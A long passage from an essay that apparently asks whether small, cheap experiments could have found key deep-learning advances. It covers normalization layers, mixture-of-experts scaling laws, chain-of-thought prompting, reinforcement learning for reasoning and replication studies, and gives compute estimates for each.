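By the time Santurkar and colleagues published, the batch normalization paper had more than 6,000 citations and most deep learning models used the method by default. So researchers had found, improved and adopted the method without a correct theory of why it worked. More compute wouldn't have produced the theory sooner, because the noise experiment used the same small CIFAR-10 network and researchers could have run the experiment in 2015.

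The mistaken theory did help, because it gave Ioffe and Szegedy a reason to try normalization inside the network. Researchers had known since the 1990s that normalizing a network's inputs speeds up training, and the theory implied that normalizing the inputs to every layer would help too. Ioffe and Szegedy worked out much of the rest by trial and error. In early experiments, they computed the averages separately from the gradient, and the model blew up. Suppose a layer adds a constant to its signal and normalization then subtracts the mean. A gradient step that ignores the normalization may increase the constant, but subtracting the mean cancels the increase, so the loss stays the same and the constant keeps growing. They fixed this by including the normalization in the gradient calculation.

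The exact form of the method doesn't seem to matter much. Santurkar and colleagues tried three other ways of measuring the scale of the signals, and all worked about as well as batch normalization, so they suggested that its success might be "somewhat serendipitous". When many nearby designs work, trial and error is likely to find one, though it can still miss. Zhang and Sennrich tried dividing by the length of the signal vector, which differs from RMSNorm only by a constant factor for each layer size, and translation quality was worse than with no normalization.

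### Transformers without normalization

If nobody is sure why the layers help, they may not be necessary. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, looked at what layer normalization does in trained transformers. About 99 percent of signals pass through almost in proportion, while the few extreme ones shrink a lot. A plot of output against input looks like an S-shaped curve, so they replaced the layer with one:

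Dynamic Tanh(x) = g × tanh(a × x) + b

The function tanh is close to a straight line near zero and levels off at −1 and 1. The network learns the scale a, and the layer no longer has to compute any averages.

Language models that used Dynamic Tanh instead of RMSNorm reached a final loss within 0.01 of the RMSNorm versions at every size tested, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, with each model trained on 200 billion tokens. The largest run took about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 8,400 times the limit for a small-scale experiment but 1/250 of GPT-4's training compute. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that, in a separate test on a one-billion-parameter model, Dynamic Tanh also reduced the most extreme signals inside the model.

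The results depended on the starting value of a. The best value was 1 for a network 1,024 numbers wide, but for one 8,192 wide it was 0.2 in the attention blocks and 0.05 elsewhere. The network's depth hardly affected the best value. A researcher who tuned the method only on a narrow model could therefore choose a starting value up to 20 times too high for a wide one, and Zhu and colleagues found that high starting values make training less stable. Tests at several widths would have shown that the best value falls as width increases.

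In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) searched for a better curve using ViT-Base, an image transformer with about 86 million parameters. With the curve they chose, Derf, the model reached 82.8 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.5 percent with Dynamic Tanh and 82.3 percent with layer normalization. But models with Derf had a higher training loss than normalized ones, so their advantage came from generalizing better to new data. That advantage may be smaller in large language models, which see most of their text only once and have little chance to overfit.

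Another approach is to start with normalization and remove it gradually. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, used a gate that slowly replaces each normalization layer with multiplication by fixed numbers, which the neighbouring weights can absorb. The models they trained from scratch, on very simple stories, had only up to 30 million parameters, and their loss was 0.7 to 1.8 percent higher. They also fine-tuned already trained GPT-2 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to remove the layers, which changed the loss only slightly.

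The last normalization layer, just before the output, was the hardest to remove. Once a model ranks the right token first, it can lower its loss by scaling up all its output scores, which makes it more confident but not more accurate. The final normalization layer prevents this by fixing the scale. Without it, the scores grew rapidly until Kanavalau and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from a set scale.

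### Can a stable model show a stability benefit?

The usual small test adds a method to a working model, changes nothing else and compares the losses. In this kind of test on ImageNet, batch normalization cut the number of training steps needed by a factor of 2.3. Much of the larger benefit appeared only when Ioffe and Szegedy raised the learning rate to a level at which the original network could not train. A test that keeps the old settings misses most of the benefit of added stability, because it measures the method only where the old network was already stable.

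This also makes compute-equivalent gains a poor measure of normalization's benefit. Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of less than 2 for normalization, and Sanderson and colleagues found a combined gain of 3.5, but both figures come from comparing runs that finished. A run that diverges never reaches the target loss, so no amount of extra compute would let it match the normalized run.

Researchers can see stability benefits in small models by using a high learning rate to push training towards failure, as the Qwen Team did at moderate scale. The same test should work for normalization, since Zhu and colleagues found that larger image transformers failed more easily with both layer normalization and Dynamic Tanh, and that lowering the learning rate helped.

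The runs also have to be long enough to expose late failures. When Zhu and colleagues removed the S-shaped curve and kept only the learned scale, a small image transformer reached 58.5 percent accuracy before training failed. Anyone who stopped the run earlier would have concluded that the curve was unnecessary.

Some failures appear only on unusual inputs. Kanavalau and colleagues describe earlier work in which Baroni and colleagues removed layer normalization from GPT-2 models one layer at a time. The largest model's loss on ordinary web text rose only from 2.48 to 2.51, but on a more varied collection of text it rose from 2.47 to 130 because of a few extreme sequences. The three smaller models showed no comparable increase, though the gated method later avoided the problem in the largest model.

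It is therefore still uncertain whether frontier-scale models can do without normalization. Hyper-connections also looked stable in models with a billion parameters but became unstable at 27 billion. The benefit of removing normalization is modest compared with this risk. Dynamic Tanh cut the time per training step by 8 percent in a 7-billion-parameter model, so if a breakdown meant restarting training, raising the chance of one by 8 percentage points would cancel the saving.

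The earliest convincing evidence for batch normalization is the ImageNet comparison with and without the layer, because the MNIST test used outdated neurons. RMSNorm's total comes from Barnett. Layer normalization's total is a rough upper estimate based on its longest run, which took a month.

| Method | Earliest convincing evidence (FLOP) | Founding paper (FLOP) | Time to wide adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
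| Batch normalization | 1.7 × 10^19 (first sign: 4 × 10^12) | At least 3 × 10^19 | Under a year |
| Layer normalization | About 4 × 10^16 | Perhaps 10^19 | About a year |
| RMSNorm | 6 × 10^18 | 1.4 × 10^20 | About four years |

Residual networks used batch normalization by the end of 2015, and the transformer used layer normalization in 2017. Adoption of RMSNorm took longer, but according to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), most open-weight language models released after 2023 use it.

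## Mixture-of-experts models

A transformer made of the parts described so far uses all its parameters on every token, so a model that can store more also needs more arithmetic. Mixture-of-experts models avoid this by running only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, on each token. Two large studies reached opposite conclusions about whether the benefit shrinks or grows as models get larger. The study that predicted a growing benefit used much less compute, and its prediction fits later experience better.

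### Routing and load balancing

In most language models of this kind, the experts take the place of a feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. A small router gives every expert a score for the token, keeps the k highest scores and turns them into weights with a softmax. The layer then computes

output = sum of weight × expert's output, over the k chosen experts

Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 for a token, and k is 2. The first two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the computer doesn't run the other two for that token. The arithmetic per token therefore depends on the active parameters, while the memory depends on the total parameters.

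Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, put such a layer between two LSTM layers. Each expert had about a million parameters and each word went through four of them, so the experts did four million multiplications per word however many there were. The LSTM layers did another four million. At six operations per active parameter, training took about 50 million FLOP per word:

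| Experts | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training FLOP per word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.4 million | 8.4 million | 50 million | 45.0 |
| 32 | 38 million | 8.4 million | 50 million | 39.7 |
| 256 | 273 million | 8.6 million | 52 million | 35.7 |
| 4,096 | 4.3 billion | 8.9 million | 53 million | 34.1 |

These counts leave out the vocabulary tables. If the largest model had used all its parameters on every word, training would have taken 26 billion FLOP per word, nearly 500 times as much.

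Routers tend to pick the same few experts. Those experts then get more training, which makes the router pick them even more often. When Shazeer and colleagues trained a model with 256 experts without correcting for this, the busiest expert got 18 times the average load and perplexity was 39.8. Adding a penalty for uneven use cut the busiest expert's load to 1.1 times the average and perplexity to 35.6.

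Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, used a simpler penalty:

penalty = 0.01 × n × sum of f × P over all n experts

Here f is the share of tokens that go to an expert and P is the average probability the router gives it. With four equally used experts, the penalty is 0.01 × 4 × 4 × (1/4 × 1/4), or 0.01. If the router sends every token to one expert with probability 1, the penalty is 0.04. Each expert can take only a limited number of tokens, and any extra tokens skip the layer through the residual connection.

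### From whole models to layers

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced mixtures of experts in 1991. Their mixture was the whole model and didn't save any computation. In 2013, David Eigen, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and Ilya Sutskever used mixtures as layers inside a deeper network, which they tested on MNIST digits and speech. They also suggested that a network might run only some of its experts.

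Shazeer and colleagues made that work four years later. Each of the models in the table took roughly 6 × 10^17 FLOP to train, which would take an H100 under half an hour. Shazeer and colleagues thought earlier attempts had disappointed partly because the datasets, with at most 600,000 images, were too small to train so many parameters. Their own results support this: with 65,536 experts, perplexity was 30 percent below that of an LSTM that used as much compute after 10 billion words of training, and 39 percent below it after 100 billion. A researcher who tested the idea on a small dataset could easily have missed most of the benefit.

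They had also guessed that a router needs to compare at least two experts per token to learn anything. Fedus and colleagues showed that one is enough. Their model with 64 experts needed 60,000 training steps to match the performance that T5-Base, an ordinary Google transformer, reached in 450,000. Those 60,000 steps took about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, equivalent to 32 hours on an H100.

The well-known sevenfold speed-up comes from a comparison with T5-Base, which was a weak baseline. By step 450,000, T5-Base had been trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, far more than is efficient for a model of its size. The speed-up over T5-Large, which does 3.5 times as much computation per token, was only 2.5-fold.

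*DeepSeekMoE* (2024) describes a design with many smaller experts, plus a few shared ones that process every token. A version with 16 billion parameters matched Meta's Llama 2 7B with about 40 percent of the computation. The developers had first tested the design at 2 billion parameters and later began scaling it to 145 billion. The total of 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP in Barnett's catalog therefore mostly reflects how far they scaled the design, rather than how much computation they needed to find it.

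### Two scaling laws

In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) fitted a formula to 168 models trained at DeepMind, with 15 million to 1.3 billion active parameters and up to 512 experts. Adding experts helped at every size but helped larger models less. According to the slopes for the best of three routing methods, 64 experts cut the loss by about 14 percent in the smallest model and 8 percent in the largest.

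Without a correction for very small and very large numbers of experts, the formula is

log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d

The formula predicts that adding experts stops helping once a model has enough active parameters. The benefit depends on b + c log N, where N is the number of active parameters, and disappears when this sum reaches zero. For the best method, b was −0.108 and c was 0.009, so the sum reaches zero when log N is 12, at a trillion active parameters. With unrounded numbers, the limit is 937 billion for that method and about 85 billion for the other two.

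Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, reached the opposite conclusion. They varied the length of training and the size of the experts, both of which the DeepMind team had kept fixed. They split each expert into up to 16 smaller ones and had the router pick proportionally more of them, which leaves the number of active parameters unchanged.

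| | Clark and colleagues | Krajewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 15 million to 1.3 billion | 3 to 85 million |
| Training tokens | 130 billion for every model | 16 to 130 billion |
| Size of an expert | Same as an ordinary layer | Full size down to a sixteenth |
| Compute of the largest run in the fit | 10^21 FLOP | 2 × 10^19 FLOP |
| Benefit in larger models | Shrinks and disappears | Keeps growing |

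Their formula extends the one DeepMind fitted to ordinary, or dense, transformers:

L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

G is the number of pieces each expert is split into, N is now the total number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. With the best settings for each compute budget, the formula predicts a compute-equivalent gain of 20 at 10^20 FLOP and more than 40 above 10^25 FLOP. The gain of more than 40 is an extrapolation across nearly six powers of ten.

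The same formulas give a gain of about 16 at 3 × 10^18 FLOP, a run that one H100 could finish in two hours. The gain grows with compute, but much more slowly than the transformer's gain over the LSTM, and most of it is already present at this small scale.

### The fixed choice that misled

Most of the error in the predicted limit came from the training length. The DeepMind models were trained on 130 billion tokens, which is about 8,700 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 100 for the largest. At the predicted limit of 937 billion parameters, it would be 0.14. Nobody would train a model that large on so little text, and a model that is short of data can't make much use of extra parameters.

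Clark and colleagues had some evidence of this themselves. When they trained their smallest model on four times as much text, its loss fell by 0.05 without experts and by 0.07 with 512 experts. They warned that the limits depended heavily on the number of tokens and would probably rise with more. They recommended using experts, and their own model with 7 billion active parameters clearly beat its dense counterpart. The limits were also fragile, because changing one slope by 0.01 would move one of them from 85 billion to 9 billion.

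The fixed size of the experts mattered less. In the later formula, splitting each expert into 16 reduces the part of the loss due to limited model size by about 8 percent, which is useful but can't make a shrinking benefit grow.

Training length is still an incomplete explanation. Krajewski and colleagues argue that dense models overtake expert models when both have seen far too little text. But at a trillion active parameters and 130 billion tokens, their formula gives a loss of 1.73 with 64 full-sized experts and 2.01 for a dense model, so it doesn't reproduce the DeepMind prediction even under DeepMind's conditions. Either the formula is inaccurate that far from its data, or the studies also differed in some other way, such as the routing method.

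The second study was better than the first because it varied training length. More compute would not have fixed the first study. The second study's main runs took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP in total, or around two weeks on one H100, which is half the compute the first study used to train a single model with 1.3 billion active parameters.

It also fixed some choices, including giving each expert layer 64 times as many parameters as an ordinary layer in all the main runs. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) fits a formula with five variables, and none of the five earlier laws it compares includes all five variables.

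### What needed many chips

Small experiments were enough to show that experts improve predictions and that routers need balancing. Fedus and colleagues saw a benefit with as few as two experts. Sanderson and colleagues class the design as scale-dependent but acknowledge that it was already useful in smaller models. Making the design run quickly was harder.

A chip works efficiently only if it can apply the same parameters to many tokens at once. In the 2017 experiments, each training step covered about 300,000 words spread over 16 chips. When a model had 4,096 experts and sent each word to four of them, each expert received about 290 words per step on average. If every chip had kept its own copy of all the experts, each copy of an expert would have received only about 18. Shazeer and colleagues therefore kept one copy of each expert and sent each word to the chips that held its experts.

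Communication between chips becomes a new bottleneck, because chips can do arithmetic thousands of times faster than they can send numbers to one another. Larger experts help, since they do more arithmetic on each number they receive. When the team doubled the number of experts to 131,072 and the number of chips to 128 without enlarging the batch, the speed per chip fell by more than half. Someone with one chip couldn't have observed this slowdown, though a calculation could have predicted much of it.

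Memory was a problem on the hardware of the time. The 4,096-expert model had 5.1 billion parameters, including its vocabulary tables. At four bytes per number, the parameters and Adam's two running averages take up about 61 gigabytes, which would fit on one H100 today.

Some training failures also appeared only in larger models. Fedus and colleagues found in short runs with 32 experts that smaller starting weights and a more precise router calculation made training more stable. These measures kept a model with 1.6 trillion parameters stable, but not one with 395 billion that did about seven times as much computation per token. Clark and colleagues' best method reassigned tokens among experts to balance the load, but larger models became unstable unless the team shuffled the tokens first. The team suspected that the assignments leaked information about later words, and that only the larger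 models learned to use it.

### Equal memory, equal compute

Most comparisons give the mixture-of-experts model many more parameters than the dense one, and all of those parameters have to fit in memory. A company that runs models for many users might reasonably prefer a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every input.

In *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025) therefore compared expert and dense models with the same total number of parameters as well as the same training compute. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion. Expert models outperformed dense ones when about 20 percent of their parameters were active, which was the best share at both sizes. Such a model uses roughly a fifth of the compute per token, so it can process about five times as many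 tokens for the same total compute. When the team also matched the amount of data by training the expert models on repeated text, they still did better.

*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) reports a similar advantage at equal memory for sufficiently large models trained on more tokens. Samira Abnar and colleagues had found that the best share of active parameters changes with model size. Li and colleagues suspect that training length distorted that result as well, because the study trained models of up to 30 billion parameters with only 10^20 FLOP. Li and colleagues' own runs used about 9 and 30 times as much compute.

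### A slow adoption

In 2021, Fedus and colleagues blamed the slow spread of mixture-of-experts models on their complexity, unstable training and communication overhead. They added that dense models had been so successful that few people had a reason to try anything else. Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, was still dense.

Since then, most developers of large open-weight models have switched to mixture-of-experts designs. DeepSeek-V3, Moonshot's Kimi K2, Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss all use them, and Google says Gemini has used them since version 1.5. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the designs of their strongest models, so the exact share of frontier models that use mixture-of-experts is unknown.

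The earliest convincing evidence for the modern mixture-of-experts layer took about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, enough to train one model with 256 experts and one baseline that used the same compute. All the experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the layer took roughly 2 × 10^20 FLOP, based on the chip speeds measured in its language tests. Using the faster speeds that Vaswani and colleagues assumed for the paper's translation runs would more than double that total. The layer took seven to eight years to become widely adopted.

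## Methods that work only on a model that is already large

A researcher can test residual connections, Adam or a mixture-of-experts layer by training a small network from scratch. Some later advances instead change how an already trained language model works through a problem. If such a method helps only large models, nobody could have found it by training a model from scratch with 10^19 FLOP. Chain-of-thought prompting and reinforcement learning for reasoning are the best-known candidates and the hardest cases for Greenblatt's view.

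### Chain-of-thought prompting

A language model can often pick up a task from a few solved examples in its prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the intermediate steps to each example. For a question about tennis balls, an ordinary example gives only the answer, 11, while theirs also shows that Roger started with 5 balls, that two cans of 3 make 6 more, and that 5 + 6 = 11. Given such examples, a model writes out similar steps before it answers. In their illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answers 27 after ordinary examples and gives the correct answer, 9, after examples with steps.

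The Google team tested models with 350 million to 540 billion parameters, mostly using the same eight handwritten examples for arithmetic. The method helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote "fluent but illogical" steps and did worse than they did with ordinary examples. The method more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems.

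Compounding errors may explain part of this. If a model's accuracy on each step rises from 70 to 95 percent, its chance of completing a five-step solution rises from 17 to 77 percent. Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong solutions from a model with 137 billion parameters and found that 46 percent were almost correct, with minor errors such as a calculator mistake or one missing step. Scaling PaLM from 62 to 540 billion parameters fixed many of the missing steps in its solutions. A researcher who scored small models on single steps might therefore have seen progress that didn't show in the final answers, but the team didn't report such a test.

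### Added compute and inherited compute

The experiment itself took little compute. Generating or reading a token takes about two operations per parameter. If each problem takes 1,000 tokens, including the examples, testing GPT-3 on 1,000 problems takes 2 × (1.75 × 10^11) × 10^6, or 3.5 × 10^17 FLOP. That is far below the limit for a small-scale experiment, and an H100 could do it in 15 minutes. But training GPT-3 had taken 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, about 900,000 times as much.

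Added compute is what the experimenter uses, and inherited compute is what was already used to train the model. Chain-of-thought prompting needed almost no added compute, but nobody could have shown that it worked before someone had trained a very large model. Counting only the added compute would wrongly suggest that anyone could have discovered it in an afternoon in 2015.

The idea of writing out intermediate steps didn't depend on large models, though. Wei and colleagues cite 2017 work that trained models from scratch to write such steps, and 2021 work that fine-tuned an existing model to do it. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) also describes "scratchpads", which Nye and colleagues used to improve models' reasoning about programs, through both fine-tuning and prompting. Researchers needed a large model only to get the behaviour from eight examples, without a costly collection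 of written solutions to train on.

### Reinforcement learning from correct answers

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. In 2024, OpenAI used it at large scale to train o1, its first reasoning model, but didn't publish the details. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek, 2025) gave the first full account of how to train such a model.

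They started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and a program checks the final result against the known solution or runs the code on test cases. Leaving aside a second reward for correct formatting, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The training signal for each answer is

advantage = (score − group's mean score) / group's standard deviation

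If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training uses no demonstrations of how to reason. It makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, within limits that keep each update small.

After 10,400 steps of this, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard maths contest for school students, had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers had also grown much longer, and it checked and revised its own work more often. This version is called R1-Zero. For R1, the team went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, followed by more reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the same contest, compared with 79.2 for o1.

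Training R1-Zero took 101,000 hours on H800 chips, and the whole project took 147,000, which Guo and colleagues price at $294,000, or $2 an hour. That figure excludes training DeepSeek-V3, the model R1-Zero started from, which took 2.8 million chip-hours and cost $5.6 million at the same rate. It also excludes pilot runs on a model with 30 billion parameters, whose promising results gave the team the confidence to scale up. Even the added compute wasn't small in this case, since R1-Zero alone would have taken one chip eleven and a half years.

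The team had first tried models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but these failed to improve meaningfully on AIME and began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve.

The formula suggests another reason why weak models struggle. If all 16 answers are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem 15.6 percent of the time has a 93 percent chance of getting at least one of 16 answers right. That chance falls to 15 percent at a success rate of 1 percent, and to under 2 percent at a success rate of 0.1 percent.

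On this account, the starting model's skill matters more than its size, and another DeepSeek experiment supports this. Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model, reached 22.3 percent on AIME after about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, while its ordinary instruction-tuned version scored 7.9 percent. Qwen2-Math-7B came out in August 2024, a month before o1, so it could not have learned from the outputs of reasoning models. With the right starting model and suitably difficult questions, researchers could probably have seen the effect at 7 billion parameters.

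Small models also helped DeepSeek choose the algorithm. DeepSeek used a model with 2.4 billion active parameters to compare its algorithm with an older one, PPO, on MATH, an easier set of problems. PPO did considerably worse with a common default setting but nearly caught up when the team tuned that setting.

### Learning from a larger model's answers

Guo and colleagues also tested whether a smaller model gains more from its own reinforcement learning or from copying R1. They took Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it both ways:

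| Training of the 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | Graduate science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Fine-tuning on outputs from R1's development | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

The model generated more than five million answers during its own reinforcement learning. It trained on 800,000 examples, two or three times each, for the copying, which is known as distillation. The examples averaged about 5,400 tokens, so distillation took roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the same examples, scored 28.9 percent on AIME, three times the score of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Training the smaller model took about 10^20 FLOP, or two to three days on an H100.

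Other groups did much the same in early 2025 with far fewer examples. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) cites Sky-T1, s1K, Bespoke-Stratos and OpenThoughts as evidence that supervised training on a large model's reasoning is enough to make smaller models (with 3, 7 or 32 billion parameters, for example) reason well. The s1K dataset has 1,000 examples. If they were as long as DeepSeek's, training a 32-billion-parameter model on them once would take about 10^18 FLOP, or 43 minutes on an H100.

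These replications are small-scale experiments if we count only the compute they added. But they also depend on the compute used to pretrain the small model and to create the large model that wrote the examples. They show that copying reasoning takes little added compute once someone has produced it, which is little evidence that small-scale experiments could have discovered it.

Small models can also gain from reinforcement learning of their own, if they get enough of it. ProRL, a 2025 project, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way until it rivalled larger models on some benchmarks. The training took 16,000 GPU-hours, or nearly two years on one GPU.

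### Why the 2022 threshold no longer holds

The threshold of 100 billion parameters applied to models trained on the ordinary text of the time. A small model trained on enough written-out reasoning can also produce useful steps. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters got better at maths and programming after training on stronger models' solutions, even when every solution ended in a wrong answer. Many of the wrong solutions still contained valid steps. They were also closer than human-written solutions to the way the small models already wrote, which seems to have made them easier to learn from.

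Developers now add such text earlier in training. According to *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026), Olmo 3's developers included reasoning traces in a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and Nemotron 3 Nano's developers put similar examples into pretraining. Some such text also gets in by accident. DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3 only on web pages and e-books, but Guo and colleagues found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

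This makes it hard to settle the historical question by rerunning old experiments. A new small model may benefit from chain-of-thought prompting only because larger models wrote part of its training text, so seeing a benefit today wouldn't show that the method never needed a large model. A fair test would use a small model trained on text from before 2022 or on worked solutions that people had written.

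### Can short runs predict longer ones?

The compute used for reinforcement learning has grown quickly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was only 3.75 percent of pretraining compute for R1-Zero, but OpenAI increased it more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3. Sutskever told Patel that, judging by what people said on Twitter, companies were by then spending more compute on reinforcement learning than on pretraining. Each long attempt at a problem takes a lot of compute and teaches the model relatively little.

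Researchers would therefore like to compare methods without running each one to the end. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out whether this is possible. They measured the share of held-out maths problems that a model solves and fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R is the share solved after using compute C, and R0 is the share at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

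For their longest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, they fitted the S-curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours. It predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the results up to 100,000 hours followed the curve closely. A power law, the usual form for pretraining, predicted from the same data that the model would eventually solve every problem. The S-curve forecast is good, but it covers only a doubling of compute, whereas OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 covered a factor of 1,000.

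Short runs can easily pick the wrong method if researchers just compare scores. These are fitted values for three versions of the team's recipe on the same model:

| Version | Ceiling (A) | GPU-hours to half the gain (Cmid) | Share of its gain after 5,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 answers per step, up to 14,000 tokens each | 0.610 | 2,542 | 79% |
| 2,048 answers per step | 0.645 | 10,909 | 21% |
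| Up to 32,000 tokens per answer | 0.645 | 11,272 | 18% |

The top version is far ahead after 5,000 GPU-hours but ends up behind both of the others. The ceilings differ by more than the 0.02 margin of error the team estimated from three repeated runs. Fitting the curve to the first half of each run correctly predicted that the slower version would win, so researchers could identify the better method from a shorter run if they looked at the shape of the curve as well as the latest score.

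Even these shorter runs were large. The team usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of its fits because early results can be erratic. By comparison, an H100 needs only seven hours for 10^19 FLOP. Before any reinforcement learning, the team fine-tuned the model on 32 billion tokens of reasoning text, which took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. They call this stage "small-scale", which fits Josephson's point about how laboratories use the word. A much smaller model would get through its early phase with less compute, but they didn't test whether the methods would rank in the same order on it.

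The effect of some changes also depended on the rest of the recipe. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version. In the finished recipe, it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model.

That larger model, Llama 4 Scout, outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This comparison leaves out pretraining, so some of the apparent saving is compute Meta had already spent on Scout.

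Because these methods start from a trained model, the table needs a fourth column, alongside the three facts for each method, for the compute used to train that model. For reinforcement learning, the earliest evidence is the run on Qwen2-Math-7B. The estimate of that run's compute assumes 512 answers per step and 1,000 tokens per answer. The total for the DeepSeek-R1 paper is an upper limit based on chip time for R1-Zero and R1.

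| Method | Earliest convincing evidence (FLOP added) | Founding paper (FLOP added) | Inherited compute (FLOP) | Time to wide adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | About 7 × 10^17 | Roughly 10^20 | 3 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | Under a year |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | About 3 × 10^20 | Up to 2 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-V3) | Under a year |

In December 2022, *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* already listed several variants of chain-of-thought prompting. By mid-2025, the developers of Qwen3, Magistral and MiniMax-M1 had published reports on reasoning models they had trained with reinforcement learning.

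## Whether small experiments can predict results at large scale

Josephson and Greenblatt both accept that many inventions first worked in small experiments. They disagree about whether someone limited to small experiments could have told which ideas would still help in models trained with a million times more compute. Some well-known attempts to generalize from small experiments failed, though rarely just because the experiments were small.

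### Published improvements that did not hold up

By 2021 researchers had proposed dozens of changes to the transformer, but few people used them. To find out why, Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt many of them in one Google codebase and trained them all with the same settings (*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, 2021). Their baseline, an ordinary transformer, had 223 million parameters and took about 2 × 10^19 FLOP to train, equivalent to about 15 hours on an H100.

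Of the 51 variants in the main results, 15 ended with a lower loss than the ordinary transformer, and only seven beat it by 0.03 or more. Four of those seven were gated versions of the feed-forward step, including SwiGLU. The other three, two of them mixture-of-experts designs, added many parameters but used only a few of them on each token.

Bad tuning or faulty code could have caused some of the failures. Narang and colleagues tried 25 other versions of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer, and lowered its loss from 2.40 to 2.265. The ordinary transformer had reached 2.182 after the same number of steps. They also asked the inventors of 12 methods to check the code, and the six who replied found it correct. They concluded that many published gains probably depend on details of one implementation or task.

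The problem here is that published results did not carry over from one set-up to another, which has little to do with scale. The common test was careful, and it was a better guide than the original papers even though its scale was only about twice the limit for a small-scale experiment. SwiGLU, RMSNorm and mixture-of-experts layers all did well in it, and all three are now common in large language models.

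Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 modifications, most of them newer. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters and scored them on 12 benchmarks. To measure the noise, they trained the baseline three times from different random starting points, and its average score varied by about 0.2 percentage points.

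Six modifications beat the baseline by more than twice that amount. But with 19 comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold, there is a 62 percent chance that at least one useless method will look significant. Only two, Softpick and HybridNorm, passed a stricter threshold that corrects for the number of comparisons.

Zhao and colleagues then trained some of the models again with 3 billion parameters. Training with HybridNorm broke down in all three attempts. The other five methods stayed ahead of the baseline, as did two whose earlier lead had been within the noise, but the ranking changed, and Softpick fell from first place to sixth. Results from the smaller models were good predictors of whether a method would help, but not of which would help most. This is a weak test, though, because the larger runs used only about 2.5 times as much compute. They also shared a single baseline run, so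 if that run went badly by chance, all seven methods would look better than they were.

### The wrong scaling law

A mistaken scaling law had more expensive consequences. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used fairly small models to work out how to divide a growing compute budget between parameters and text. They concluded that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power of 0.73, so a model trained with 1,000 times more compute should have 155 times as many parameters and 6.5 times as much text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found an exponent of 0.50, which means multiplying both by about 32. They used this result to train Chinchilla, which outperformed larger models trained with similar compute.

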